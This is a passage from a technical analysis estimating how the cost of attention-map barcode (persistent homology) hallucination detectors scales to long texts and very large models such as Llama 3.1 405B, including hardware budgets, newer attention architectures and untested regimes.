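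The theorem is about the output of a transformer with specially chosen weights, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut for computing the barcodes of trained heads. But it means that no general method can compute full attention in time that grows much more slowly than n² per head. An H0 detector's running time also grows as n² per head, so longer texts should not keep making it slower relative to the model, although they will for a detector that needs n³ steps.

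### Scaling up the 2022 timings

Cherniavskii and colleagues' timings for 512-token texts allow a first estimate for longer ones. Computing H0 for BERT's 144 heads took 2.41 seconds, and computing RTD took 94.5 seconds. A text of 131,072 tokens is 256 times as long, so H0 would take about 44 hours if its time grows as n², and RTD would take about 50 years if its time grows as n³.

Llama 3.1 405B has 112 times as many heads as BERT-base. If each head took as long to process as in BERT-base, computing H0 would take 205 days and computing RTD would take 5,600 years.

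These figures assume a Tesla K80, a GPU from 2014, with unlimited memory. It actually has 12 GB, and at eight bytes per edge, Ripser++ would need about 275 GB for the RTD graph of a single head. The H0 estimate also leaves out the extra time needed to sort a longer list of edges, which could nearly double the estimate. However, some of the 2.41 seconds is overhead that doesn't grow with the length of the text.

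The exponent matters much more than any of this, and a measurement at one length can't determine it. The table shows how the RTD estimate for 144 heads depends on the exponent.

| Assumed growth | Time for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|
| n² | 72 days |
| n³, like the number of triangles | 50 years |
| n^3.73, as measured for matrix reduction on random points | 2,900 years |

CodeTD's timing gives a similar range. Its overhead was 5.3 seconds for 1,024 heads on texts of about 215 tokens, which would become 23 days with quadratic growth and 38 years with cubic growth. Because CodeTD computes both H0 and H1, the true figure would be closer to the upper end once the triangles account for most of the computation.

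### A budget for current hardware

Newer hardware and software change the H0 estimate far more than the H1 estimate. The estimates below cover all 16,128 heads of Llama 3.1 405B on one text of 131,072 tokens. They assume a server with 128 CPU cores and eight GPUs, where each GPU sustains 10^15 operations per second and reads 4 TB per second from its memory. They are based on operation counts and benchmarks because nobody has published a program that does the whole computation.

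| Step | Basis of the estimate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 1.8 × 10^17 operations | 22 seconds |
| Recomputing the scores | 3.5 × 10^16 operations | 4 seconds |
| Dense H0 | Up to 17 passes over every weight | 5 minutes to an hour |
| H1 with t = 0.05 | 1 to 117 seconds per head on one core | 2 minutes to 4 hours |
| Dense H1 | Cubic growth from RedZeD's benchmarks, one head at a time | 3 to 5,000 years |

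The H0 estimate replaces Prim's and Kruskal's algorithms with Borůvka's, which suits a GPU better. In each round, the program finds the shortest edge leaving each component and adds all these edges at once. The number of components at least halves each round, so 17 rounds are enough for 131,072 tokens. If reading the weights from memory is the only limit, the rounds take about five minutes for all heads. The upper figure allows for a program that runs about ten times slower, which is common for graph algorithms on GPUs.

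Five minutes is about 1/60,000 of the 205 days from the BERT timing. The old program took about 130 nanoseconds per edge because it computed H0 on a CPU and had fixed overhead for every head. By contrast, the eight GPUs can read about 8 trillion edges per second at four bytes per weight. The 2022 timing is therefore of little use for estimating how long H0 must take on a long text.

For thresholded H1, the row sums limit each head to 2.6 million edges and 24.9 million triangles. The lower figure of one second per head is an assumption based on a full 512-token complex, which has about as many triangles. The upper figure is Ripser's time for 50,000 points with 2.2 million edges. That benchmark went up to H2, so it probably overstates the time for H1. It also used 8 GB of memory, so 128 simultaneous runs, one per core, would take 1 TB.

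Computing dense H1 for every head is out of reach on any plausible assumption. RedZeD took 4.6 seconds for 12,000 random points in a square, which scales to 1.7 hours per head. It took 0.4 seconds for 450 points with random pairwise distances, which scales to 114 days per head. Attention maps could take any time in this range, or less if a strong hub fills the loops early. Even at 1.7 hours per head, a hundred machines would need 11 days to process every head for one text.

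For only ten heads, dense H1 would take 17 hours in the favourable case, while dense H0 would take at most a few seconds. A TOHA-style score for a 500-token answer to a 100,000-token prompt would take even less time, because it needs only about 1% of the attention weights.

At about a million tokens, computing dense H0 for all heads would take between 6 hours and 3 days. The limits on edges and triangles for thresholded H1 would grow only eightfold, if 0.05 is still a useful threshold at that length.

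### Heads as points on a long text

If the points are attention heads instead of tokens, the complex stays the same size however long the text is. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) computes a barcode this way from a model's last 15 layers, flattening each attention map into a vector.

In Llama 3.1 405B, 15 layers contain 1,920 heads. For a 131,072-token text, each head's vector has 8.6 billion entries that the causal mask allows to be nonzero, but the program needs only the distances between vectors, which it can add up in blocks of 64 rows. For each block, it recomputes those rows for all 1,920 heads, which take up about 32 GB in 16-bit numbers, and adds their contribution to every pairwise distance. Computing the distances takes about 3 × 10^16 operations, or 4 seconds on the eight GPUs. The complex then has 1,920 vertices and at most 1.2 billion triangles.

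This would make H1 affordable at any length the model itself can handle, but only for loops between heads, not tokens.

### Are short texts a guide to long ones?

The budget assumes that an attention map for 131,072 tokens behaves like a larger version of a map for 512. This may not hold, because attention patterns can change with text length. *DAM* (2025) shows maps from three heads of Llama 3.2 3B at 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens. In one head, each token attends mainly to the tokens just before it in texts of up to 64 tokens, but this pattern has faded by 256. In another, a slanted pattern appears between 64 and 128 tokens but does not settle into a regular shape.

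Under a causal mask, adding tokens to a text leaves the earlier rows of the map the same, so the change must come from the new rows, where each token can attend to more tokens. *DAM* relies on patterns that persist, which it extracts from a short map and extends to longer inputs. Only some heads can be extrapolated this way, and three heads are too few to show whether most can.

How evenly attention spreads over long texts also depends on how a model scales its attention scores. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analyse a simplified model that multiplies the scores by a factor β. If β is too small, attention becomes nearly uniform and the tokens' representations collapse into a single direction. If it is too large, each token attends only to itself. The transition between these two regimes occurs when β grows like log n, where n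 is the number of tokens. They say this explains why YaRN, a method for extending context length, and the Qwen models use logarithmic scaling.

At both extremes, the H1 barcode of a long text would be almost empty, and nearly all the H0 bars would have a length close to 1. If attention is uniform, all the distances between tokens are nearly equal, so every loop closes almost as soon as it opens. If each token attends only to itself, every distance is 1. Two models of the same size could therefore produce very different barcodes from the same long text if only one rescales its attention scores.

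### What newer architectures change

Many recent models no longer use full attention in every layer, partly to reduce the computation needed for long texts. The effect on barcodes depends on the kind of change.

In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to a fixed number of tokens before it. A window of 1,024 tokens allows at most 134 million edges in a text of 131,072 tokens, or 1.6% of all pairs. Gemma 3, an open model family from 2025, uses such a window in five of every six layers. The remaining layers still produce full maps, so the total work for dense H0 falls only by a factor of almost six.

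In learned sparse attention, the model selects which tokens to attend to. In DeepSeek-V3.2, also from 2025, each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier ones, so the number of edges grows in proportion to n and is at most 268 million for 131,072 tokens. Each token can form up to about 2.1 million triangles with pairs of earlier tokens, so a head may have up to 275 billion triangles. That is over a thousand times fewer than in the full complex but about 11,000 times more than a threshold of 0.05 allows, so computing H1 would still require a threshold.

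Latent attention, which DeepSeek-R1 uses, greatly reduces the memory needed to generate text but not the number of attention maps. It compresses the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one short vector per token, but each head reconstructs its own keys from that vector and computes its own softmax weights. Grouped-query attention does not reduce the number of maps either, because heads that share keys still have different queries.

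Linear-attention and state-space layers have no softmax map. They summarise the earlier text in a fixed-size state that they update with each token. For a linear-attention layer, one can still calculate how strongly each token influences a later one, but these values need not be positive or add up to 1. Then 1 − a is no longer a meaningful distance, and the row-sum limits on edges and triangles no longer hold.

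Some models combine linear-attention layers with full-attention layers. Kimi Linear, an open model from 2025, has one full-attention layer for every three linear ones. A barcode detector could use only the full-attention layers and process about a quarter as many maps, but it would miss whatever happens in the other layers. HalluZig would be affected most, since it follows loops from each layer to the next.

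Saha and colleagues argue that replacements for full attention that run faster than n² have lost accuracy as models grew. If so, the largest models will keep at least some full attention, and there will still be some maps from which to compute barcodes. Judging by hybrid models, the largest models may keep full attention in only a few layers.

### Who can run the method

Outside users can't access the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude, so only the developers could compute barcodes from them. Block-wise extraction also needs the queries and keys, which users can't access either. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* notes that further validation is needed on proprietary and larger models.

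An outside user can have an open model read the closed model's text and use the open model's attention maps instead, as HalluZig and CodeTD's tests did with other open models. For a long text, the open model must handle the same context length.

Voronkova and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, whether programs generated by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B were correct. Its answers were more accurate than predictions from CodeTD's attention features, which came from the 6.7-billion-parameter model, apparently because DeepSeek-R1 worked through the code step by step. A classifier that used both the answers and the features did best. The experiment doesn't extend CodeTD to a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, because Voronkova and colleagues did not analyse that model's attention maps.

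### The limits of what has been tested

There appears to be no published barcode result for attention maps from a text of more than 10,000 tokens or a model with 70 billion or more parameters. The largest model studied is CodeLlama-34B. Voronkova and colleagues used it to generate ten solutions to each HumanEval problem, limiting the prompt and solution together to 512 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has about 12 times as many parameters and 5 times as many attention heads, and a text of 131,072 tokens would be 256 times as long. Samaga and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters. They expect the patterns they found to appear in larger models because these share the transformer architecture, but they leave testing this to future work.

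The newest study, *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (AlMarri, 2026), is even smaller in scale. AlMarri computed H0 barcodes for BERT's 144 heads on sentences of 4 to 47 tokens. On sentences from unfamiliar sources, a classifier using ten barcode summaries per head had a Matthews correlation of 0.438, compared with 0.508 for one using four simple attention statistics per head and 0.545 for BERT itself. The difference between the two classifiers could be due to chance, since its 95% interval just includes zero. AlMarri did not measure running time and checked the spanning-tree program on graphs of at most 64 vertices.

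One of AlMarri's observations matters more for long texts than for short ones. A classifier that receives both the sum S and the mean of the finite H0 bars can recover the number of tokens:

n = 1 + S / mean

Voronkova and colleagues found that solutions are less often correct when they or their prompts are longer, so a detector that appears to recognise errors could partly be measuring length. CodeTD reduces this risk by dividing its divergences by the number of tokens. Any test on long documents would have to compare the detector with one that uses only length.

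*Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?* (Sayeedi, 2026) mentions "long-context manifolds" in the rest of its title, but its texts have only 150 to 300 tokens. Sayeedi avoids attention maps because of attention sinks, and instead builds graphs that link tokens with similar internal representations. The models have at most a few billion parameters, and the method measures shortest paths, not barcodes.

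A test at intermediate lengths would be feasible. RedZeD's benchmarks suggest that the dense H1 barcode of one head would take between 1.4 seconds and 5 minutes at 4,096 tokens. A model with 1,024 heads would then take between 11 seconds and 40 minutes per text on 128 cores. Researchers could compute the dense and thresholded barcodes of the same texts, compare the accuracy of the two detectors, and measure how the running time grows from 512 to 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. That would replace the assumed exponent with a measured one, although the longest text in the budget would still be 32 times longer than the longest one tested.
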